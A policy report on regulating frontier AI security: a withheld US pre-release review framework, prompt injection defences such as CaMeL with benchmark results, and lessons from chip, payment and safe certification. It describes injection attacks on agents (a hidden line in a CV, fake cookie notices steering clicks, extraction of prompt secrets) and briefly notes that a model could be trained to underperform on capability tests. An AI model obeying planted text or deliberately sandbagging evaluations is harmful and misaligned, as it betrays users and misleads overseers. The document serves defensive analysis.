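Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should deal with models of this kind. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues summarize the order in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely, starting with selected "trusted partners".

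Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the government used its separate export-control powers against Fable 5 less than two weeks later, and one person familiar with the case told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers now have a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary process.

The threshold concerns what a model can do and doesn't by itself set a standard for how well the safeguards have to work. A model could cross it and still be safe to release behind strong safeguards. Developers mainly need to know what the government expects of a model that has crossed the threshold, and the government hasn't made this public.

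The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but didn't publish the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in its 30 October reply the government withheld all 60 pages, including a seven-page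 document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. As well as training a model to pass a published safety test, a developer could train it to perform badly on the tasks in a capability test, so that it stays below the threshold. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry American officials most. These arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a framework than to others:

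| Part of the framework | What secrecy gains | What secrecy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers can't train for them | Outsiders can't check them for faults |
| Threshold | It is harder to keep a model just below it | Developers can't tell whether a model is covered |
| Safeguards expected of covered models | Attackers learn less about the defences | Developers don't know what to build |
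| Procedure and deadlines | Almost nothing | Developers can't plan a release, and nobody can check for equal treatment |

Seven pages could hardly contain a full set of hacking tasks, so the government could probably publish most of the document without revealing the tasks. It could black out the threshold if necessary.

The secrecy also doesn't apply equally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If those companies saw the threshold or the methods, the developers with the most money for tuning a model are the ones who know what to tune it for. Smaller developers get no notice, and the public can't check whether the government applies the same rules to large and small developers. A coalition from the left and the right has called for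 the framework to be published. Anthropic, which lost its model for more than two weeks under rules it couldn't have read beforehand, also wants a "durable, transparent process" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

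## Whether design rules can replace test scores for prompt injection

A fixed threshold and a reasonable-expectation standard both depend on how well a model resists attack. Prompt injection allows a third kind of requirement, which limits what the system around the model can do even if an attack fools the model. A drafter might write:

> Text from anyone except the user and the operator may not determine which actions an agent takes. The agent may send data, spend money or delete files only if a trusted source supplied the details or the user has confirmed them.

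Rewording an attack doesn't make this rule obsolete, because the rule doesn't mention any attacks. It also gives the developer fair notice, since the developer can check its own design and code before release and an inspector can repeat the check. SQL injection is an encouraging precedent. David C writes that those attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults.

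A language model can't separate instructions from data as a database can. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can always trick it into misusing its privileges, and he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. A simple version, which came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A model reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control.

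### How CaMeL handles an email

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and also act for its user, so it can't give up its privileges. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. Willison proposed this split in 2023, and CaMeL adds checks on the data that passes between the models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with an example much like this email assistant.

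Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a group's messages and email him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. It fetches the messages, gets Bob's address from them and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The planner never sees them.
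3. The reader, a second model with no access to tools, extracts an address from the messages.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who is allowed to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the action, its details and their tags, and then allows or refuses it.

If someone plants an instruction in the messages to forward the user's files, the reader may follow it, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker can't change the wording of the email either, because that came from the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves this more generally for a mathematical model of such systems, showing that changing untrusted data can't affect any value labelled as trusted. The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is and however often the attacker tries.

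The guarantee doesn't cover the address. The planted text could give the attacker's address as Bob's, and then only the policy could stop the email. But a policy that blocks addresses from untrusted messages would also block Bob's real address, because both have the same tag. The system could look Bob up in the user's contacts, if he is there, or ask the user to confirm the address. A user who gets many such requests may start approving them without looking.

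CaMeL's approach would have prevented the resignation letter that OpenAI's browser agent sent in testing, because a plan for writing an out-of-office reply wouldn't need a step that emails the chief executive. The approach wouldn't have protected the recruiter whose model scored CVs, because a rule about actions can't protect a judgement that the user has asked a model to make from untrusted text. The plan there is to read each CV and record a score, and the candidate's hidden line changes the score without changing the plan.

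### The cost in completed tasks

*AutoDojo* tested CaMeL on 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed and the higher of the static and adaptive attack success rates.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
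| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed 15 tasks instead of 38. The tradeoff looks worst on Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted nearly every attack. There, CaMeL prevented about five of the 389 attacks, but the agent lost 17 of the 57 tasks. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that makes bank transfers, but hardly for one that suggests restaurants.

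Most of Haiku's losses came from workplace chat tasks, where its score fell from 95.2% to 23.8% with CaMeL. It completed 55% of the travel tasks with or without CaMeL. Users specified everything in 13 of the 20 travel tasks but in none of the 21 chat tasks, where the agent had to get details such as a recipient from what it read. This is the problem described earlier with Bob's address. GPT-5.4-mini shows the same pattern. The other three models also completed fewer travel tasks with CaMeL, perhaps because they were worse at writing a complete plan in advance. Better models might write better plans, but a policy still couldn't distinguish two addresses with the same tag.

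CaMeL's few security failures were all in travel tasks, possibly because a travel assistant often makes recommendations, which planted text can bias without changing any action the assistant takes.

Someone also has to write policies for each set of tools. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, its creators reported that agents using CaMeL completed no tasks. No attacks succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent does nothing. A less restrictive design called ROPE checks only where the sensitive details of an action came from. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, but up to 6.4% of attacks succeeded. Four of the six researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

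### Whether training and filters could do the job more cheaply

A developer might prefer to avoid losing those tasks and rely on filters or training instead, but filters often fail once the attacker adapts. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every static attack, but *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time after only six rounds of revision, in which the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. Attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user's request let the content the agent read determine what it should do, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but it fits OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow instructions.

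*AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded less often than the static attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, they succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 50.4%. This happened because the program had to report a newly written attack even when one of its starting examples worked better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so a low success rate for adaptive attacks doesn't show that a defence is strong if the static attack succeeds more often.

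Training can also fail against attacks it didn't anticipate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the June 2026 study in which the leading defences on static tests failed up to 50% of the time, compared each defence's worst static result with its worst adaptive one. On one small model, the average worst-case failure rate rose from 21.7% on static tests to 41.8% on adaptive ones. Part of the rise comes from the choice of cases, since the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one only 40 vulnerable ones. The researchers attribute the failures to defences that judge whether a text looks like an attack, because an attacker can change the wording and keep the same goal.

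Their own remedy is still a form of training, in which the model learns to check whether each action follows from the user's request. After this training, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another. If these tests also used 240 cases, those rates represent seven and nine successes. They didn't compare this defence with CaMeL, because they thought a fair comparison needed tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on untrusted text.

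OpenAI has had similar success on a larger scale. It used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to generate training examples for GPT-5.6, which became "highly resistant" to that attacker.

 

According to TechRepublic, planted instructions still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. That may be good enough for some products, but an attacker can send the same email to a million people. If each person's agent had a 3.77% chance of obeying the email, about 37,700 agents would obey it. Even at 0.1%, about 1,000 would.

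In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attackers tried to make agents leak private data. They succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence and 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions. A simple version of CaMeL's split between planner and reader prevented these leaks, because the reader never had access to the private data.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) also favour controls outside the model, but their evidence is weaker. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker, acting as the user, try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model alone failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked answers containing text from the instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

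However, the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so an answer that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. When the researchers combined all the other defences without this filter, 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. A model can't reveal a password it never received, so their advice to keep secrets out of prompts is more convincing than the filter result.

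### Agents that use a screen or work together

CaMeL works best when an agent has a short list of tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent that operates a computer has actions such as "click here", which could close a window or make a payment depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents. Because the planner can't look at the screen, it must write instructions in advance for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

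Planted text still couldn't add new steps, but it could influence which of the planned branches the agent took. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy can't easily prevent it, because the same click can do different things on different pages. They therefore tried having a second model check what the first one saw, but that defence again depends on how well models resist attack.

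Systems with several agents need a different extension. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), text planted in a database reaches the agent that queries it, and then the agent that coordinates the work. The text must keep its "untrusted" tag as it passes between agents. If the next agent mistook another agent's report for a user's request, the planted text would reach a planner.

Nikolaou and colleagues built software that maps every path an agent's plan could take and checks the paths against rules before the agent does anything. One rule is that the agent may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. The software rejects some safe plans because it treats loops cautiously. But unlike a test score, which covers only the attacks someone tried, its checks cover every path in the plan.

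### What a law could fix for years

These results are compatible with the December 2025 warnings from David C and OpenAI that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both were describing models that can't reliably tell instructions from data. CaMeL leaves this weakness in place and limits its consequences. OpenAI's product was a browser agent, so its statement that deterministic guarantees are "challenging" also fits Foerster and colleagues' results.

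Official advice since then has continued to emphasise limiting harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. It also suggests considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it listed privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than it should have, among the risks.

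A legislature could therefore fix some parts of a design rule for years, but would have to leave others open:

| Part of the requirement | Could it stay fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan | Yes, where the tools have clear meanings | It holds whatever the attack says |
| Payments, disclosures and deletions need trusted details or confirmation | Yes | The consequences of these actions change little |
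| The model that reads untrusted text has no access to secrets it doesn't need | Yes | It can't leak what it never receives |
| Which sources count as trusted | No | Accounts get hacked and products add new sources |
| How well a screen-reading agent resists deception | No | It depends on the model and the attacker |
| Whether summaries and scores are accurate | No | Planted text can distort them without changing any action |

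Even the fixed parts need testing, because the interpreter and its policies are software and can have bugs. An inspector could change the untrusted text many times and check that the agent never takes an action outside its plan. Attack tests or a duty of reasonable care would still have to cover the parts that can't stay fixed.

A fixed rule would also exclude some products. A user who tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list posted online is letting untrusted text determine the agent's actions, which the draft rule forbids. The law could allow this if the user approves each action, or limit such agents to actions that are easy to undo. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

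### Why the rule doesn't work for jailbreaks

CaMeL can build a safe plan because it trusts the user's request. In a jailbreak, the request is the attack, so the planner has nothing safe to work from. Lowering the model's privileges to the user's doesn't help, because the harm comes from an answer the user reads. A simple filter can't check answers against a list, as it can with passwords, because there are too many ways to word dangerous instructions. A model or a classifier has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and an attacker can try to fool it.

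Design rules can still limit what a jailbroken agent does directly. If a developer prevented its agent from connecting to outside networks, whoever asked, the agent couldn't attack a company's servers itself. But the user could copy the code the agent wrote and run it on another computer.

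## What security certification has shown

Governments and industries have certified the security of chips, payment systems and safes for decades. Some schemes set fixed tests, some require evaluators to consider what attackers can do at the time, and several mix the two. These schemes are old enough that researchers have found serious flaws in certified products and traced how evaluators missed them.

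### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to attack its product, and a public body such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Makers of the chips in bank cards and passports often aim for the toughest level of attack testing, which requires a chip to resist attackers with "high" attack potential.

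Evaluators decide what counts as high by giving points to every attack that works, following *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rulebook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An attack earns more points if it takes longer or needs more skill, secret design information, sample cards, expensive equipment, or special test samples that criminals would struggle to get.

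Evaluators score each attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card with the discoverer's instructions, and add the two scores. Thiebeauld (2015), in slides on smart-card evaluation, gives the example of an attacker who uses statistics to extract a secret encryption key from a chip:

| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
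| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Design information | Critical (very few people have access): 6 | Public: 0 |
| Sample cards | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26 points, which is "moderate" on ENISA's scale (25 to 30). A chip with this weakness would fail at the toughest level, where a chip must have no weakness that an attacker could exploit with an attack scoring below 31, the start of the "high" range.

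Small judgements can change the outcome. ENISA classes equipment as specialised if it costs between €10,000 and €200,000, and as bespoke above that. If this attack needed bespoke equipment and five weeks of discovery, it would score 32 and the chip would pass. If the critical design information leaked onto the internet, the score would fall to 20, or "basic", even though the chip was the same. The score also falls, more slowly, as equipment gets cheaper.

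Common Criteria combines a fixed threshold with a judgement about current attackers. The pass mark stays at 31, but an attack's score depends on the tools and knowledge available when the evaluator rates it.

The rules are also meant to help different laboratories reach similar scores, which CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, gives as a reason for having a common method. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. An evaluator who hasn't finished an attack may estimate how long the rest would take, but must base the estimate on measurements, and a lucky success isn't enough. The manufacturer can challenge the score, and the certification body settles any dispute. Evaluators of AI models, whose measurements of expert hours vary widely, could adopt most of this procedure.

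The word "certified" means little unless the certificate states what kind of attacker the evaluation considered. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, says that an evaluation at a lower level considers only basic attackers. The evaluator reports remaining weaknesses that the next class of attacker could exploit, but need not report those that only stronger attackers could. A buyer worried about expert attackers would learn almost nothing from such a certificate.

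### How the list of attacks stays current

Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of trying. ENISA's rulebook therefore describes nine families of attack, including cutting into a chip, disturbing it with light, and measuring the electricity it uses. Evaluators must consider all nine and select those that suit the product. The list isn't exhaustive, and ENISA encourages laboratories and manufacturers to search for new attacks. CESTI LETI says that smart cards needed their own scoring table partly because attacks on them were developing extremely quickly.

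A group of chip makers, card companies, laboratories and certification bodies compiles the list. The public version describes each family of attacks only in outline, and evaluators get detailed examples from the certification bodies. A regulator could do the same for jailbreaks, so that developers would know which kinds of attack to expect without the regulator publishing instructions for carrying them out.

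The scoring also changes as knowledge of an attack spreads. When a laboratory invents a technique, the time spent developing it earns points. After a date the certification body chooses, that time no longer counts, because later attackers can reuse the work. Such a rule would have made the AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak, which relied on a public attack, easier to interpret.

Turning the group's work into law is slow, though. The current EU rules are based on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), published that February. ENISA's version was ready a year later, and the final version is dated 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a web page the agency has since updated. The process took 22 months, although the main changes were clarifications.

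A 22-month delay might be tolerable for chips, whose makers often can't change them after sale. For language models, it would leave the official list several generations behind. Lawmakers could avoid the delay by requiring evaluators to use the technical group's latest list. They would then have to decide who sits in the group, because manufacturers who help write the list have a reason to leave out attacks that their products handle badly.

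### ROCA: a flaw that the evaluations missed

In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* how to recover secret RSA keys made by chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer. RSA is a common method of encrypting and signing data. To make an RSA key, the chip multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get a public number. The key is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the public number.

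Infineon's software built each prime with a formula:

> p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, so only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together contain only 99 bits of randomness. An attacker can guess a and then calculate k. After the researchers found a way to cut the number of guesses, breaking a 2,048-bit key took at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores.

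The flaw, which became known as ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices by the researchers' estimate. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonians with identity cards, they found 71,417 vulnerable keys. Infineon had introduced the code by 2012 at the latest, and products containing it held both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. (FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for encryption products.)

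Infineon gave evaluators the library only as compiled code, which would have made the formula harder to spot. But Nemec and colleagues had neither the compiled code nor the source code. They found the flaw because the keys the chips produced had an odd statistical pattern. An evaluator could have tested a large batch of keys for such patterns.

In slides on the Estonian cards, Ansper (2017) stresses that a certificate doesn't show that a product is secure against every threat. Evaluators already had a warning about weak keys from 2013, when Bernstein et al. recovered 184 secret keys from government-issued smart cards that their makers advertised as certified. Those cards had faulty random-number generators, a different flaw from Infineon's, but researchers could detect both from the outside.

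ROCA is much better evidence that certification can miss a flaw than that a fixed rule can cause one. FIPS 140-2 required primes to have certain mathematical properties, which gives manufacturers one reason to construct them instead of picking them at random, but Nemec and colleagues think Infineon probably used its formula for speed.

### TPM-FAIL: an attack that was already on the list

Updating the list of attacks wouldn't have prevented the next failure. A trusted platform module, or TPM, protects a computer's secret keys, often on a separate chip. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found in 2019 that some TPMs took slightly different amounts of time to sign data depending on a secret number. An attacker could calculate the secret key by timing many signatures.

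One of the vulnerable products was an STMicroelectronics chip with Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. Evaluators had known about timing attacks since the 1990s. *TPM-FAIL: TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019) concludes that certification "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for".

A jailbreak standard could fail in the same way. If it required evaluators to "consider multi-turn attacks", one laboratory might try three scripted conversations, while another might let a skilled tester work for a week. Both could truthfully report covering the category. A standard therefore needs to set a minimum effort for each kind of attack.

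### EUCLEAK: 80 evaluations and one missed flaw

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes another timing flaw in Infineon's software, which went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, bought a cheap programmable card with an Infineon chip and measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions as it signed data. The time taken by one calculation varied slightly with a secret number. He used this variation to extract the secret key from the card, and then from a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites.

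The attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, then about a day of computing. Roche estimates that a sufficient set-up costs about €10,000, although he also used an oscilloscope that cost a further €30,000. Discovering the attack was much harder. The project lasted two years, with long pauses, and he gave up on it for a while.

The attack would score about 24 points on ENISA's table. Discovering it would add 15, because that takes more than a month of expert work with specialised equipment and a similar card to practise on. Repeating it would add nine. Even with higher scores for time and skill, the total reaches only 30. The most secure chips must withstand attacks that score below 31, so the score would have revealed the problem if an evaluator had found the attack.

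The 80 evaluations weren't independent, so they are weaker evidence of security than their number suggests. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be about 0.02%. But Roche lists 77 certification reports for only 19 chip models, all from one manufacturer. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators of finished products also rely on the chip's certificate instead of repeating its evaluation. This saves money, but a mistake in the original evaluation carries over to every product built on the chip.

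The same would apply to AI products. If 80 companies build chatbots on one model and each gets a certificate, a regulator has much less evidence than the number of certificates suggests. Testers would need to attack the shared model and its safeguards again, preferably with a different team each time.

A new certificate also does little to help people who own the old product. Infineon corrected its software, and the BSI issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But owners can't update the firmware on a YubiKey. Yubico, which makes the keys, was apparently refusing to replace individual customers' devices because it considered the risk low, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

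These cases don't show how often certified products fail, because researchers publish the attacks that work, and nobody can count the attacks that certification prevented by making manufacturers fix flaws before sale. Roche himself advises people to keep using an affected YubiKey rather than go without one, since it still protects them from phishing, which is far more common than someone stealing the key and attacking it with an oscilloscope.

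### FIPS 140: certificates that discourage repairs

US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use products validated under FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate a specific version. If the developer changes the relevant code, even to fix a security flaw, the validation doesn't automatically cover the new version.

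An agency may then have to choose between a validated product with a known flaw and a repaired one that isn't validated. The developer faces a similar choice, because revalidation costs money and can take months. In December 2013 the OpenSSL project, whose free software encrypts much of the web's traffic, announced that one random-number generator in its validated module didn't work at all, even though it had passed the required tests. The project decided not to fix the bug, partly because changing a validated module is so expensive. This did no harm, since nobody could have been using the broken generator, but a developer could leave a serious flaw in place for the same reason.

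A requirement can also create a flaw. In June 2019 Yubico announced that its FIPS-validated YubiKeys could produce partly predictable numbers just after start-up. The FIPS version runs extra self-tests when it starts, and some of their data stayed in memory where random numbers should have been. Yubico's ordinary keys didn't have this problem. Yubico got its corrected firmware validated at the end of April, about six weeks before the announcement.

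Officials have since made it easier to repair certified products. NIST offers a faster review for changes that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, published a policy that favours patched encryption software over validated versions with known flaws.

AI developers change their safeguards far more often than encryption companies change their modules. If a certificate covered only the exact version tested, Anthropic would have lost its certificate when it trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. A better rule would let a developer make urgent repairs immediately and keep its certificate while an evaluator retests the model within, say, 30 days. The retest is necessary because a repair can weaken something else or, like Anthropic's, block more harmless requests.

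### PCI DSS: the company that was compliant until the breach

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, and large retailers need an annual assessment against it. The American chain Target passed one in September 2013. Two months later, attackers entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by mid-December they had taken the details of about 40 million cards.

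The card industry's standard reply to such cases is that the company must have stopped complying after its assessment. In 2009 Ellen Richey, then Visa's head of risk, said investigators had never found a breached company compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which both investigates breaches and assesses companies, said the same in 2015 about ten years of its own cases.

Verizon reported that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. At that rate, if compliance gave no protection, the chance that ten randomly chosen breached companies had all lapsed would be about 3%. A long run of breaches in which no victim was compliant therefore looks like strong evidence that the standard works.

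However, investigators examine breached companies more thoroughly than others. They search for weeks, know where the attackers got in, and can nearly always find a requirement that somebody neglected. If any lapse is enough to reclassify the company as non-compliant, no breach can ever count against the standard. In a fair comparison, inspectors would examine breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, without knowing which were which.

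The industry's reply also removes much of the certainty that makes a fixed standard attractive to companies. Target could prove that it had passed in September but not that it was still compliant in November. This matters for AI developers too, since some American states already give legal protection to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards. A developer might pass a jailbreak test and later loosen a filter to reduce wrongful refusals. An evaluator could settle most disputes about such changes by recording the tested configuration and comparing it with the one running on the day of the attack. A law giving AI developers similar protection would also have to say which changes end it, or any change could become an excuse to withdraw it after something goes wrong.

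The protection a company gets from complying with a list of controls also depends on how people use them. A US Senate committee's staff concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automated warnings about the attackers' software. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent system for detecting jailbreaks but nobody reading its alerts.

### Cyber Essentials: evidence for a basic checklist

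Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, has the most encouraging figures for a fixed baseline. It requires five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, timely software updates, access controls, and defences against malware. A company can certify itself by answering a questionnaire that an assessor checks. The "Plus" version adds a technical test.

The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This comparison has a selection problem, because companies that volunteer for a security certificate probably cared about security already and may also differ from others in size and line of business.

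If careful companies would make only 20% as many claims as others even without the scheme, certification would have to cut their claims by a further 60% to reach the 92% figure (20% × 40% = 8%). If they would have made 8% as many claims anyway, certification would have made no difference to claims. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the insurance data without comparing similar companies with and without certification, or the same companies before and after they joined.

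Two other pieces of evidence suggest that at least part of the effect is real. In a 2015 study, researchers at Lancaster University took 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with commonly available tools, and examined how they would affect small companies' networks. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with more than 99% of them. This supports the scheme's basic logic, though it doesn't show how well real companies maintain the controls.

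The wealth manager St. James's Place also required its more than 2,000 partner businesses to get the Plus certificate, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Because every partner had to get certified, the drop can't be explained by careful firms choosing to join the scheme. Staff training, incident reporting or other things may also have changed, so the certificate may not account for the whole drop.

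The scheme works best against attackers who try the same simple methods on thousands of companies. The nearest equivalent for models is a user who copies an old jailbreak from a website, like the one that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But some of the benefit may come from attackers moving on to less careful companies, which helps the certified company more than the public. Similarly, a user refused by one model could switch to another if it is easier to jailbreak. A baseline for models would protect the public better if it covered every model with similar dangerous abilities.

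### Safes: a fixed test with an attacker who adapts

American burglary ratings, which the testing company UL awards, state how long a safe resists an attack and with what tools:

| Rating | Working time | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Hand tools, portable power tools, drills |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws |
| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, plus cutting torches |
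| TXTL-60 | 60 minutes | The same, plus explosives |

The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, not while they plan or rest. They can study the design beforehand and attack wherever it looks weakest. The rating therefore combines a fixed threshold with an adaptive attacker, much like a jailbreak test that gives an attacking program a set budget.

European testers use a finer scale that combines time and tools:

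> resistance = (minutes × tool coefficient) + fixed points for each tool

Suppose a tool has a coefficient of 7.5 and 20 fixed points. A safe that withstands eight minutes of work with it scores 7.5 × 8 + 20 = 80. Another safe can reach the same score by withstanding a weaker tool for longer, so the formula allows different designs.

Insurers use ratings to decide how much cash or jewellery they will cover in a safe. A safe rated to resist attack for 30 minutes is very useful if an alarm brings the police within 20. An AI developer could reason similarly. If monitoring reliably detects and bans an attacker within two hours, safeguards that hold out for ten hours leave a comfortable margin, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts or practise on a copy of the model.

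A successful attack can be easier to repeat on a model than on a safe. A burglar who opens one TL-30 safe needs nearly as long to open the next, because the steel is just as thick, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and others can use it within minutes. A buyer could learn from a rating in hours how hard the model was to break once, but little about how safe it would be afterwards.

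### Key lengths, and the sudden end of HAWK

Cryptographers often announce years ahead when a method will stop being acceptable. They can do this because the amount of computation a known attack needs is fairly predictable. Each extra bit in an ordinary secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. If computers double in speed every two years, 20 extra bits keep a key safe from this attack for about 40 more years.

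NIST has used this kind of reasoning to retire several methods:

| Method | Retirement |
|---|---|
| DES, with 56-bit keys | NIST withdrew the standard in 2005 |
| RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys | Not allowed for new signatures after 2013 |
| Triple DES, for encrypting new data | Not allowed after 2023 |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Under a 2024 proposal, discouraged after 2030 and not allowed after 2035 |

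The dates sometimes come too late. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, seven years before NIST withdrew the standard. Still, companies can plan for a published date, and buyers can see when a product is about to become obsolete. A jailbreak certificate should similarly expire on a set date, even if nobody has found a new attack by then.

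The method works poorly when the advance is a better attack rather than a faster computer. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

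Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work needed to break it by far more than half. A key with 128 bits of strength should take 2^128 steps to break, while one with 64 bits should take 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody could have predicted such a drop from a schedule based on the speed of computers.

Cryptographers had seen methods fail suddenly before AI could break them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate for protection against quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had selected it for a further round of review only weeks earlier. With HAWK, the attacker was an AI model. After two years without a successful attack, NIST knew how HAWK stood up to the people who had examined it, but knew much less about how it would stand up to a new AI model.

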